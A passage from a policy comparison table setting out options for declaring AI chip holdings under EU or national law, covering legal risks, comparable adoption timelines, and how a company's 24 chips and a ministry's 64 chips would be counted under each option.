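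| Main legal risk | Existing exemptions for research and military use | Challenge under Article 114 | Challenge under Article 114; no duty for operators where a state is late | EU powers over chip exports; conflict with a later EU law | Disputes over who declares what |
| Time taken by comparable measures | AI omnibus: 8 months; AI Act: 38 months to adoption | Ozone and fluorinated gas laws: 22 months to signature | NIS2: 46 months to the national deadline | Chemical weapons laws: about 1 to 4 years after signing | Additional Protocol: over 5½ years after signing |
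| Company's 24 chips | One entry | One entry | One entry if both national laws are in force and use the same rule | 0, 24 or 48, depending on coordination | One entry |
| Ministry's 64 chips | Belgium declares them separately | Belgium declares them separately | Belgium can include them in its own law | Belgium can include them in its own law | Belgium declares them as agreed |
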